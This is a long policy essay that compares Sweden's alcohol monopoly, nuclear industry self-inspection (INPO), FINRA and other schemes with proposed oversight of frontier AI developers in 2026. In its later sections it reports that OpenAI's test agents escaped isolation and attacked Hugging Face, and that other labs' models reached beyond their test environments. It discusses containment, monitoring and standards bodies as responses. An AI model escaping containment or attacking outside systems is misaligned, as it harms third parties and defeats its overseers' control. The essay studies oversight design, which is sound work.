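Systembolaget, Sweden's alcohol retail monopoly, found a way to sell less without losing revenue. Its staff learned enough about wine, beer and spirits to guide people towards better, more expensive bottles, assuming that most customers had a fixed budget and would therefore buy less. The shops do not chill drinks or advertise products. In 2021 about 75% of Swedes wanted to keep the monopoly.

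Systembolaget needs public support because parliament could abolish it, and an internal review found that staff were constantly anxious about losing the company's special status. The need for support is a subtler pressure than the wish for profit, but it also gives the company a reason to make buying alcohol easier, since customers tend to approve of convenience. Systembolaget now delivers to homes throughout the country and offers about 28,000 products. There is no clear sign that this has increased drinking.

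A retailer that does not seek growth still has suppliers that do. When Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, it had to end its alcohol import monopoly, and Systembolaget went overnight from one close supplier to 115. In January 2003 an anonymous letter accused a shop manager of taking benefits from two suppliers in return for better shelf space. The company concluded that tens of managers had accepted bribes, and 20 lost their jobs immediately. Systembolaget's own pay rules could not remove the motive to push a product while suppliers were paying staff to do it.

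### What abolition might do

*Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly* (Stockwell, Sherk and colleagues, 2018) modelled two replacements for Systembolaget. In one, private liquor stores took over, with three times as many shops as Systembolaget had. In the other, all 6,900 Swedish grocery shops sold alcohol.

For each case they estimated the changes in shop numbers, opening hours, prices and promotion, using Swedish experts' opinions and evidence from other countries. They took the effect of each change on drinking from earlier research and added the effects together. They then estimated deaths from the extra drinking in two ways. The first applied international findings on how alcohol affects the risk of many diseases and injuries. The second used Swedish data since 1987 on how deaths from cirrhosis, injury and suicide had changed with alcohol consumption.

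| Predicted yearly change | Private liquor shops | Grocery shops |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol consumed per person | +20.0% | +31.2% |
| Extra deaths, from international risk estimates | 763 | 1,234 |
| Extra deaths, from Swedish trends | 850 | 1,418 |

The first method starts from 1,629 alcohol deaths a year, so it predicts rises of 47% and 76%. The predicted levels of drinking are plausible, since they are close to those in Denmark and Germany, where private shops sell alcohol. The predicted number of deaths is less certain. The ranges Stockwell and colleagues give for deaths under the first method allow only for uncertainty about consumption, not about how much harm the extra drinking would do. Stockwell has also received research money from Nordic alcohol monopolies, which have an interest in the answer.

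Most of the predicted increase comes from lower prices for the cheapest drinks and from the larger number of shops. A government could regulate both without owning any shops. Stockwell and colleagues answer that private sellers make such rules hard to pass, and point to Scotland, where industry-led legal battles delayed a minimum price by six years. If they are right, the monopoly's main advantage is political, because fewer businesses have a reason to fight new restrictions.

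### Buying the cigarette makers

Sweden built its system before large private retailers could resist it, but the American tobacco industry already exists. In *Capture, Redesign, Release*, Taparia and Buchanan (2025), who teach at New York University's business school, propose buying the industry. Their plan has three steps.

1. Congress "captures" a company through eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. They use Altria, which sells nearly half of American cigarettes, as their example.
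2. A purpose trust borrows the money to buy the shares and redesigns the company as a public benefit corporation. The new charter bans ordinary marketing, lobbying, research on new addictive products and any future sale of the business. The company's aims are to minimise new addiction and to serve existing smokers with dignity. Its directors might include health experts, former addicts and business executives.
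3. The government releases the company to run itself under the new charter.

At the time of the proposal, Altria's shares were worth about $80 billion and the company had about $25 billion of debt. The trust would therefore need to sell $100–110 billion of bonds, probably with a government guarantee. At 4% interest over thirty years, repayment would cost at least $6–7 billion a year. Altria earns about $12 billion a year from its operations, and ending its marketing would save another $2 billion.

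The debt payments are fixed, but the company's income would shrink if the trust succeeded. Suppose income starts at $14 billion and falls by 5% a year, ignoring tax and price rises. Level payments on $105 billion of debt come to about $6.1 billion a year, and income would drop below that in year 17. The company could clear the debt in about 14 years if all its income went to lenders from the start, but it would then have nothing left for helping smokers quit. Until the debt was repaid, the bondholders and the government guaranteeing the bonds would need people to keep smoking, much as Swedish towns relied on drinking.

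A company that stops marketing may also lose customers to competitors that continue. Taparia and Buchanan propose that the trust buy the two other large firms as well, which would give it control of about 90% of the industry but add to the debt.

In a commentary published with Taparia and Buchanan's article, the law professor Zephyr Teachout thinks the plan would fail in court. The Supreme Court's broad reading of eminent domain rests on a 5–4 decision from 2005, and she expects the present court to narrow it. She is more certain that a state-designed charter banning marketing would violate the First Amendment. Taparia and Buchanan say the trust would adopt the ban voluntarily, but that claim is hard to defend when the government creates the trust for that purpose.

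Teachout also points out that the company, once released, could amend its charter or become an ordinary business again, and the state could not stop it. A founder could reduce that risk by letting an outside body veto changes, though this would make the release less complete.

She would rather break up Altria and regulate the resulting smaller companies, which would have less political power. Her plan would cost far less and avoid the question of who controls the trust. But each smaller company would still earn more by selling more cigarettes, and competition might lower prices. Lower prices seem to matter, because in the Swedish modelling, low minimum prices caused much of the predicted rise in drinking.

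### Changing a charter after a crime

*Reconstituting Corporate Power & Accountability* (Braman, Gabaldon and Cho, 2025, *Texas Law Review Online*) proposes an easier route. Under this proposal, a US state that convicts a company of a crime, or agrees to suspend the prosecution on conditions, would require the company to do all further business in that state through a public benefit corporation. The state would specify the terms of the charter.

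Its proponents argue that the proposal should rely on state criminal law because federal agencies are retreating and federal law increasingly blocks state regulation. Companies also treat fines as a cost of doing business. A new charter would last longer than a fine, and the state would not have to buy shares.

However, the same shareholders could keep owning the company and profiting from its growth. An instruction to weigh the public benefit is much weaker than a 5% limit on what shareholders can receive, so the result would depend on how specific the state made the charter. A company might also keep its riskiest work in another state. And because the remedy requires a criminal case first, it suits a firm that causes repeated harm better than one whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

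### Who gains from another sale?

The Swedish record supports a broader rule than a cap on dividends. Nobody who can influence sales should gain much when sales rise, including managers, owners, lenders, suppliers and whoever receives the surplus. The limit on gains has to be low enough to matter, unlike OpenAI's former profit caps. If the limit is a percentage of capital, owners can still earn more by putting in more capital, so the charter should restrict that too.

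The rule suits alcohol because the harm rises with total consumption. It works less well for a technology that could cause a disaster if misused once. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers a year and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster with its product. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. With a fifth fewer customers, it is still about 55%. With all 10,000 customers and checks that stop nine out of ten misusers, it would be about 10%.

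Such a seller needs to care more about who its customers are than about how many it has. The rule still helps, because a clerk who earns no commission has no reason to accept a doubtful order. But the clerk has no reason to investigate it either, and owners with a fixed return may prefer to save the cost. The company would have to reward care directly, for example by sending in testers with suspicious orders and tying managers' pay to how many of those orders their staff catch. Pay should also depend on how many honest customers the staff turn away, or they would be safest refusing everyone.

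Even good checks on customers would miss some of the danger from AI. Neither these checks nor a limit on sales would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during internal tests. A developer's managers would also have to have no incentive to build a more capable model, which is much harder to arrange because building one brings them prestige as well as money.

### A familiar product inside one country

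Alcohol and tobacco have changed slowly, and officials can count the people these products harm. Gothenburg could wait 47 years before introducing purchase permits and still correct its mistake. A seller whose product might cause an irreversible disaster cannot learn that slowly.

Systembolaget also does no frontier research. It buys from producers who seek growth, and its wine does not become useless if a competitor makes a better one. Taparia and Buchanan recommend their method mainly for industries with a few large firms, little need for research and plenty of cash. Frontier AI has few leading firms, but it needs enormous spending on research and computers. Nobody has shown that a company could stay at the frontier of such a field while its owners and managers gained nothing from growth.

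National borders also protect these businesses. Swedes can order wine from abroad, and in some months of 2021 one online importer made more home deliveries than Systembolaget did. But home deliveries were a small part of the market. Systembolaget made just under 100,000 that year, compared with nearly 127 million shop visits. Wine is heavy and has to be shipped across the border, whereas a customer turned away by a careful AI company can use a foreign model within minutes.

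## Inspecting an industry with its own money

Unlike a single seller, an industry can restrain all its firms by paying for inspectors whom each firm must admit. American nuclear utilities have done this since 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after its operators misread a stuck valve. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

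President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, above the legal minimum. Nine months after the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit in Atlanta. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015) attributes this to a shared crisis, strong leadership from William Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum to the other utilities to join. James Ellis used to run INPO, so he knows it well but is not a neutral judge.

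The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, notes in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has an unusual relationship with the utilities, which oversee it but also gave it the authority to press them to change. INPO's board consists mainly of utility chief executives, and each utility pays according to how many reactors it owns.

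### From a visit to a grade

The most detailed public account of INPO's methods comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied them in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO then inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. Of the about 20 people on a team, a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing and reviewing the report. On site, they watched operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, a real start-up or shutdown.

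In December 1985 an INPO team visited Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania with two working reactors. The team went earlier than usual because the last visit had found performance declining. The evaluators wrote up their observations by area, and under operations they noted poor housekeeping, leaks that staff had been slow to find, and many problems with operators' performance. They recommended clear standards and told managers to hold workers and supervisors to them.

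On 3 January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent extracts with recurring problems marked in the margin to the chief executive of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. Four days later INPO went through the findings with the chief executive at an exit meeting. Pate had also asked for a private discussion of the overall grade, which was a 5, the lowest. A small team returned in April to check on progress.

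At a conference each year, usually in November, INPO's president also tells the utilities' chief executives every site's grade in a private room. There were 26 chief executives in 2011. About 40% of sites received a 1, most of the others a 2, and 10 to 15% a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the larger dinner, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

INPO now also monitors plants between visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says INPO collects data on components, monthly power output and the number of unplanned events, which executives can compare with results across the industry.

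### Why utilities listen

INPO issues no regulations and has no legal authority over its members, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's investigative agency. It relies instead on outside pressure.

Some of the pressure on a utility to improve comes from other executives. Joseph Rees calls the system "communitarian regulation" in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the fullest study of the early years of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Officials told him that before Three Mile Island, each utility behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, the utilities understood that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. A chief executive whose plant got a poor grade therefore had to face other executives who had a stake in its safety and knew enough to reject a bad excuse. They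 could also lend him staff.

Utilities also have a financial reason to stay in INPO and earn good grades. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, covers damage to a plant and the cost of replacing its electricity, and it charges less for sites with top INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and by 2011 none had tried. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO, thinks a plant outside it would be nearly impossible to insure.

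He also traces INPO's founding to the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law that makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's insurance covers. The Act probably explains less than he suggests, because in 1979 the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor, and the utilities had far more to lose if the public decided their plants should close.

The NRC, which can fine a utility or close a plant, reinforces both pressures. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and reports serious problems at particular sites. GAO found that the NRC's resident inspectors had to read INPO's reports but could not keep them or base regulatory action on them. This separation protects INPO's access to candid staff, but the NRC still relied on INPO in other ways. In the early 1980s, the NRC cut its special inspections of plant management from ten a year to between three and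 six because INPO was doing similar work.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric resisted all this pressure for more than two years. Much of the evidence comes from a letter by Pate that the utility's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin 1988). In January 1985, INPO had told the company that its managers were unwilling to confront poor work. A year later, after the grade of 5, Pate thought the executives were so defensive that he sent the chief executive a special letter.

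The company made some changes, and INPO raised the grade to 4 after a visit in October 1986. In the following months, operators were sleeping on shift. Six engineers from General Electric, hired late in 1986 to make the control room more professional, told managers what they saw. When that had no effect, they reported it to the NRC, which ordered both reactors to shut on 31 March 1987. According to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the NRC no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run them safely.

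The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order. Pate's letter is better evidence, because he wrote it within ten months of the order and had good reason to claim credit for INPO. He first mentions sleeping operators in his chronology's entry for the shutdown. Peach Bottom also kept its permission to operate for more than a year after receiving a grade of 5, which by 2011 would trigger a shutdown.

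INPO had more influence once the reactors had stopped. The company's recovery plan put most of the blame on the operators. In August 1987, INPO told a committee of the company's directors that the fundamental problem was corporate management and that improvements under the plan were unlikely to last. The NRC agreed, and in September its chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked the executives in what a spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give" (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation*, 1987). INPO graded the plant 5 again. At the exit meeting in October, the chief executive asked why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

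In December the company refused to show INPO the material from an internal investigation. It relented only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts. An INPO manager then went through about seven inches of paper. In the interviews, people described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

Pate wrote to the company's directors on 11 January 1988. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", blamed the corporate office for it, and asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues. He resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), and other top executives also lost their jobs.

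INPO had correctly identified weak management three years earlier, but it could not make the company act until the NRC had closed a plant, which then earned nothing. INPO's main achievement was ensuring that the executives were blamed as well as the operators.

### Safer reactors and the credit for them

American reactors have improved greatly since 1979 on three measures that Ellis gives. The share of time a typical reactor was available to produce power rose from 63% to 92%, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none, and workers' collective radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports a similar rise in running time.

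Researchers cannot easily tell how much of this INPO caused, because every American utility with a reactor joined, leaving no plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after the same accident, operators gained experience, some weak plants closed, and electricity deregulation later gave many owners a stronger reason to keep reactors running. Running time is also partly a commercial measure, and a plant can operate reliably for years while a rare hazard develops.

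That happened at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a cavity through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back high-pressure water. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, argues that because INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, effective enforcement by INPO would correct a declining plant before it broke the law. He cites outages of more than a year at Davis-Besse and at D. C. Cook in Michigan as evidence that this enforcement failed. His test is strict, since nobody can count the declines that INPO stopped in time. But the oil spill commission reported in 2011 that INPO had given no site a 5 since the late 1980s, so Davis-Besse never received the grade that should have closed it.

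Outsiders cannot settle the matter because INPO keeps its grades and reports secret. INPO says that publicity would make managers defensive and less candid. The argument has some merit, though Philadelphia Electric's managers were defensive even when the reports were confidential. Secrecy has also kept safety information from the public. GAO found about twelve cases in two years in which the NRC dropped a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

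### FINRA and the brokers who have to join

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) relies much less on shame. Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. According to FINRA's industry figures, it had 3,184 member firms and 639,723 registered representatives in 2025, too many to gather for a private meeting.

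FINRA has a governing board of industry and public representatives, and it writes rules with advice from its members. It must file rule changes and new fees with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them for comment and must approve most rules before they take effect. The SEC also examines FINRA's budget, pay and regulatory work. Some firms have challenged FINRA's public powers as unconstitutional because it is a private body.

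FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists 970 routine examinations, which FINRA targets by risk. At that rate, an average firm would get one about every three years. FINRA also worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations that had a specific cause, and its computers process an average of 885 billion market events a day to look for manipulation.

FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm. It can also bar a person from working for any member firm, which usually ends that person's career in the business. People from member firms sometimes help decide cases, and the losing side can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to the courts. In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people and suspended 235. It also suspended four firms and expelled one. It imposed $77.6 million in fines, ordered $17.1 million in restitution to customers, and referred 1,729 cases to the SEC and other authorities.

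FINRA employed about 3,700 people at the end of 2025, down from 4,200 a year earlier. Its operating revenue was $1.663 billion, mostly from members' fees. Fines do not count towards the operating budget or staff pay, and FINRA (2026) says it could meet its budget without imposing any. Inspectors therefore have no financial reason to invent offences. Members still have a say in how much they pay for their own policing, and FINRA gave them $150 million in rebates for 2025, nearly twice what it collected in fines.

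Critics disagree about whether FINRA is too soft or too harsh. Its disciplinary actions fell by 22% in 2025, from 552 to 431, after a decade of decline (InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*, 2026). Fines rose, but without a single $26 million penalty against the trading company Robinhood they would have fallen by 15% (Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*). The drop in cases could reflect weaker enforcement, better conduct, or FINRA's growing practice of encouraging firms to fix some problems before it opens a formal case.

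Small firms have long complained that FINRA picks on them because they cannot afford to fight back (InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*, 2026). But nearly nine in ten members are small, so they would face most of the cases even if enforcement were even-handed. A more serious complaint is that FINRA has missed fraud. In 2009 a committee of its board reported that FINRA had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme years before it collapsed. FINRA's legal monopoly and large budget did not help, because staff doubted that the certificates Stanford was selling fell within its authority.

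### Promises that nobody enforces

The chemical industry started Responsible Care in Canada in 1985, after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made its members promise to follow codes on pollution and safety. In its first years the American programme had no outside inspections, and no government agency enforced the codes.

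Andrew King and Michael Lenox published the best-known test of the programme in 2000. They used the US government's inventory of toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Members did not reduce their pollution faster than the others, and there was evidence that they reduced it more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that such programmes are hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the reputation of membership without doing what the programme requires. The association later required outside certification.

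The oil spill commission viewed the programme more favourably, noting that the association could expel a member and citing research in which executives of leading firms put pressure on laggards at industry meetings. Both accounts may be right, since executives can press one another without much effect on emissions. Members were still subject to ordinary environmental law, so Responsible Care is a test of unenforced promises rather than of an industry with no regulator.

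Two other cases in the commission's report come closer to that. From 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which covered a gap in the law. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market. That year a dam in Tennessee released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. Utilities had opposed regulation of the ash and offered a voluntary plan, and the federal environmental agency had backed away from regulating it.

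The oil industry's regulator borrowed its safety standards from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group. Industry officials told the commission that those standards increasingly represented the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could already meet. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. INPO does no lobbying, which makes it easier for it to set a standard that some members fail.

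### Whether AI developers meet the conditions

INPO works as well as it does because an accident at one utility hurts them all, it has few members, their performance is measurable, and a credible regulator backs its inspectors. FINRA manages with thousands of members because the law lets it impose penalties that INPO cannot.

The easiest condition for the AI industry to meet is having few members, because there are only a few leading frontier developers. But Chinese companies are unlikely to join an American body, and a new company could reach the frontier before anyone had persuaded it to join.

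AI developers only partly share one another's fate. A catastrophe could bring strict laws for all of them, but a smaller accident may send customers to a competitor. After the Hugging Face breach, nobody closed OpenAI's rivals or charged them for the damage. Developers could create a common interest by contract. Suppose five of them agree to split equally any accident costs above the responsible firm's own insurance, and one has a 2% chance each year of an accident with $10 billion of such costs. Each of the others then expects to lose 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million a year. Together the four expect to lose $160 million a year, well above INPO's whole 2010 budget of $99 million. That would give them a good reason to pay for inspections of the fifth, but also a good reason not to sign a contract with it.

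Competition would also make it harder for AI developers to inspect one another. Ellis describes nuclear power as unusual because utilities mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and kept no secrets from each other. AI developers sell to the same customers and guard their training methods. An expert visiting from a rival would be best able to spot a weakness, but also to copy a breakthrough. DeepMind had a similar problem when guests at its safety board meeting went on to back OpenAI. An AI inspectorate would therefore need mostly permanent staff. INPO matches industry salaries to recruit people as good as those they inspect, and matching frontier developers' pay would be far more expensive.

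Inspectors could partly measure a developer's performance by tracking unauthorised connections, the share of tests under monitoring, and the number of days between a breach and an alarm. At OpenAI, twelve days passed between the start of the agents' activity and the company's own alarm. Such figures would help inspectors judge how carefully a developer runs its tests, but would be much less useful for predicting what its next model might do. Inspectors who visited every two years would also miss several generations of models.

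The most important condition, a regulator that can stop the work, is largely missing in the United States. No federal agency licenses frontier developers as the NRC licenses reactors. If an inspectorate gave a developer a 5, no regulator could shut down the work the way the NRC shut down Peach Bottom. In Europe, the Commission's powers may not cover models that a company uses only internally.

A government can put some of the missing pressure on companies without writing every safety rule itself. The oil spill commission observed that the federal government controls access to offshore oil and could make membership of a safety institute a condition of drilling. The government could set a similar condition for federal AI contracts or permits for large data centres. The commission also warned the oil industry not to put its new safety body under the American Petroleum Institute, but the industry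 did so when it set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011.

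## The standards bodies proposed for frontier AI in 2026

Most AI executives who want an industry-funded inspectorate have modelled their proposals on FINRA. Demis Hassabis published the first detailed plan on 14 July 2026, one day after OpenAI's agents finished attacking Hugging Face and two days before Hugging Face announced the attack.

Hassabis was responding to the US government's export-control order in June, which froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment and agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call". The government had shown it could stop a release, but developers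 could not know in advance when it would do so or what would satisfy it.

### Hassabis's plan

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, asks the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight. Industry would probably provide most of the money, and the body would need a lot of it to attract world-class staff and run large-scale tests.

The body would work roughly like this:

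1. It picks a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and a threshold on each. Any organisation whose model reaches the thresholds becomes a "Frontier Lab", and everyone else is exempt. The rules could apply to models from any country, including open models, which anyone can download.
2. Frontier Labs share each new model for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.
3. The body works with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceives people or gets around its safeguards.
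4. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a model must pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.
5. If the danger grows, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs.

In his essay, Hassabis puts independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board but does not promise them a majority. He described an independent majority only in his interview with Axios. For Project Mario, he had worked out how many directors each side would appoint. Anyone who adopts his plan for a standards body should do the same, because the companies that pay for the body will also want to control it.

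Because "up to 30 days" sets only a maximum, a developer could hand over its model the evening before release and still comply. The rule needs a minimum too. Even 30 days may be too short to answer difficult questions like the ones METR has raised about the Hugging Face breach.

Defining the frontier by benchmarks has a clear advantage over a fixed limit on computing, which better training methods would soon make obsolete. But the body cannot test a model it has not received, so it would have to rely on developers to say that a new model qualifies. Hassabis expects developers to want the label, which he told Axios would be a "prestige kind of asset". Prestige may attract a young company looking for customers, but it is less likely to persuade a developer that expects its model to fail the tests.

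The developers would also help write the first tests. Hassabis wants the body to create its own secret tests later, so that nobody can train a model specifically to pass them. He suggests updating the tests about every three months at first.

The biggest gap is that the compulsory test applies only to released models. The internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach might therefore never have reached the standards body. Hassabis would encourage Frontier Labs to keep strong internal security and vet key staff, but would not require either.

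A coordinated slowdown could cover internal work, but it is the vaguest part of the plan. Hassabis does not explain who would decide that a slowdown was necessary or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Competitors that agree to slow down may also need protection from competition law, which a private body cannot give them.

### From a federal plan to a private one

The White House seemed interested at first. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, say Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had helped develop it. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC would supervise the new body, as it does FINRA. The SEC is an odd choice to oversee AI, but Fortune says it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation.

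Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) found that Hassabis, Amodei and Altman, who head the leading companies, all wanted the United States to set the rules and wanted them to cover only the few models that could cause a catastrophe. They differed on whether the government should have the final say. Amodei wanted a federal agency, similar to the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases as soon as it was set up.

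OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other reported details of the project come from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) summarises that report for The Next Web, which had not verified it.

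By this account, the companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, have discussed well-known candidates for chief executive, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration, so they decided to go ahead without the government. Later reports, which Stan also summarises, add that the authority's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and who may work as an outside auditor. None of these reports explains how it would enforce them.

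If these reports are right, the companies have copied FINRA without the law that makes it effective. A developer that left the Authority could keep selling AI, so the Authority could be as weak as Responsible Care was in its first years.

Having only three founding members makes agreement easier but gives each of them great influence. The Authority would lose much of its credibility if any of them left, so its staff would find it hard to rule against a member that threatened to leave.

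### The White House accord

The administration chose a looser arrangement. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his new name for AI, with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection. Each company would:

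- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them independently;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, but it leaves open making these steps law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was already seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Some of the promised steps were not new; OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, already had board committees for safety.

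Auditors under the accord check only whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company that intended to monitor only half of its tests could pass such an audit, so somebody outside the company needs to decide what the controls should achieve. The Standards Authority could do this for its members, and it could also decide who is qualified to be an auditor. The two schemes therefore complement each other, even though they have separate origins.

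Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and named Jay Clayton to lead it (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Clayton chaired the SEC during Trump's first term, so he knows from experience how a government agency supervises FINRA. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

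On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of the six companies and set the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) carries a Reuters summary that quotes the White House statement. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes one sentence of it more fully in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

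| Deadline | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that keep models from entering other systems unexpectedly |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

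These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September. Journalists can ask each company in January who its auditor is. But the companies promised only a plan for the technical controls by December and gave no date for the controls themselves. The minimum standards are internal, and a company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty.

OpenAI already presents the agreements it signed with four outside assessors on 16 November as fulfilling its side of the accord. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible and likes the choice of assessors, but notes that Altman promised more in September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The accord may have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet.

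*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a separate federal framework for frontier models as a "de facto" licensing system. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. A company that kept every promise in the accord might still have to wait for official approval.

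### The scientists' letter

On 13 October, roughly 400 scientists published a letter that dealt with containment more directly than either the accord or Hassabis's plan. They asked for isolation by default for models capable of cyberattacks, an international body to set containment standards, and a registry of failures.

The scientists' rule of isolation by default would require developers to justify connecting a dangerous model to a network. At present, they can connect a model unless somebody objects. The rule would apply to internal tests as well as products, so it would have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI had meant to isolate those models, and they got out. The rule would therefore need a standard for how well isolation must work and someone to check it, which is presumably why the scientists also want an international body.

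Isolation is much easier to require during testing than after release. Customers want AI agents to search the web, write to databases and run software, and a model that can do these things well can often attack computers too. If the rule also covered released products, developers would ask for so many exceptions that the exceptions would in practice determine what was allowed.

The registry is the cheapest of the three requests and may be the most useful. AI developers need a way to share lessons, as nuclear operators needed one before Three Mile Island. By the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments. If the first case had been entered in a shared registry, the other companies might have checked their own tests. But companies will hesitate to report embarrassing failures if a regulator or competitor can use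 the reports against them. Airlines and nuclear utilities have dealt with this partly by keeping some reports confidential, which limits public scrutiny.

The body Hassabis proposes would eventually have more power than the one in the scientists' letter, because it could keep a model off the American market. The scientists' body would set standards, but national governments would have to enforce them. However, it would cover work before release and be international from the start. Hassabis would start in the United States and hopes that other countries will later agree to shared standards. An American body would be quicker to create, but other governments would have less reason to trust it.

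### Amodei's proposed law

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI's leaders both published proposals that went further than Hassabis's. In his September essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had called for slower progress through embedded evaluators, cooperation between governments and industry, and talks with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law based on five principles. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* give the details:

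1. **Risk assessment.** Developers assess the risks of models that they train and use internally, as well as those that they release.
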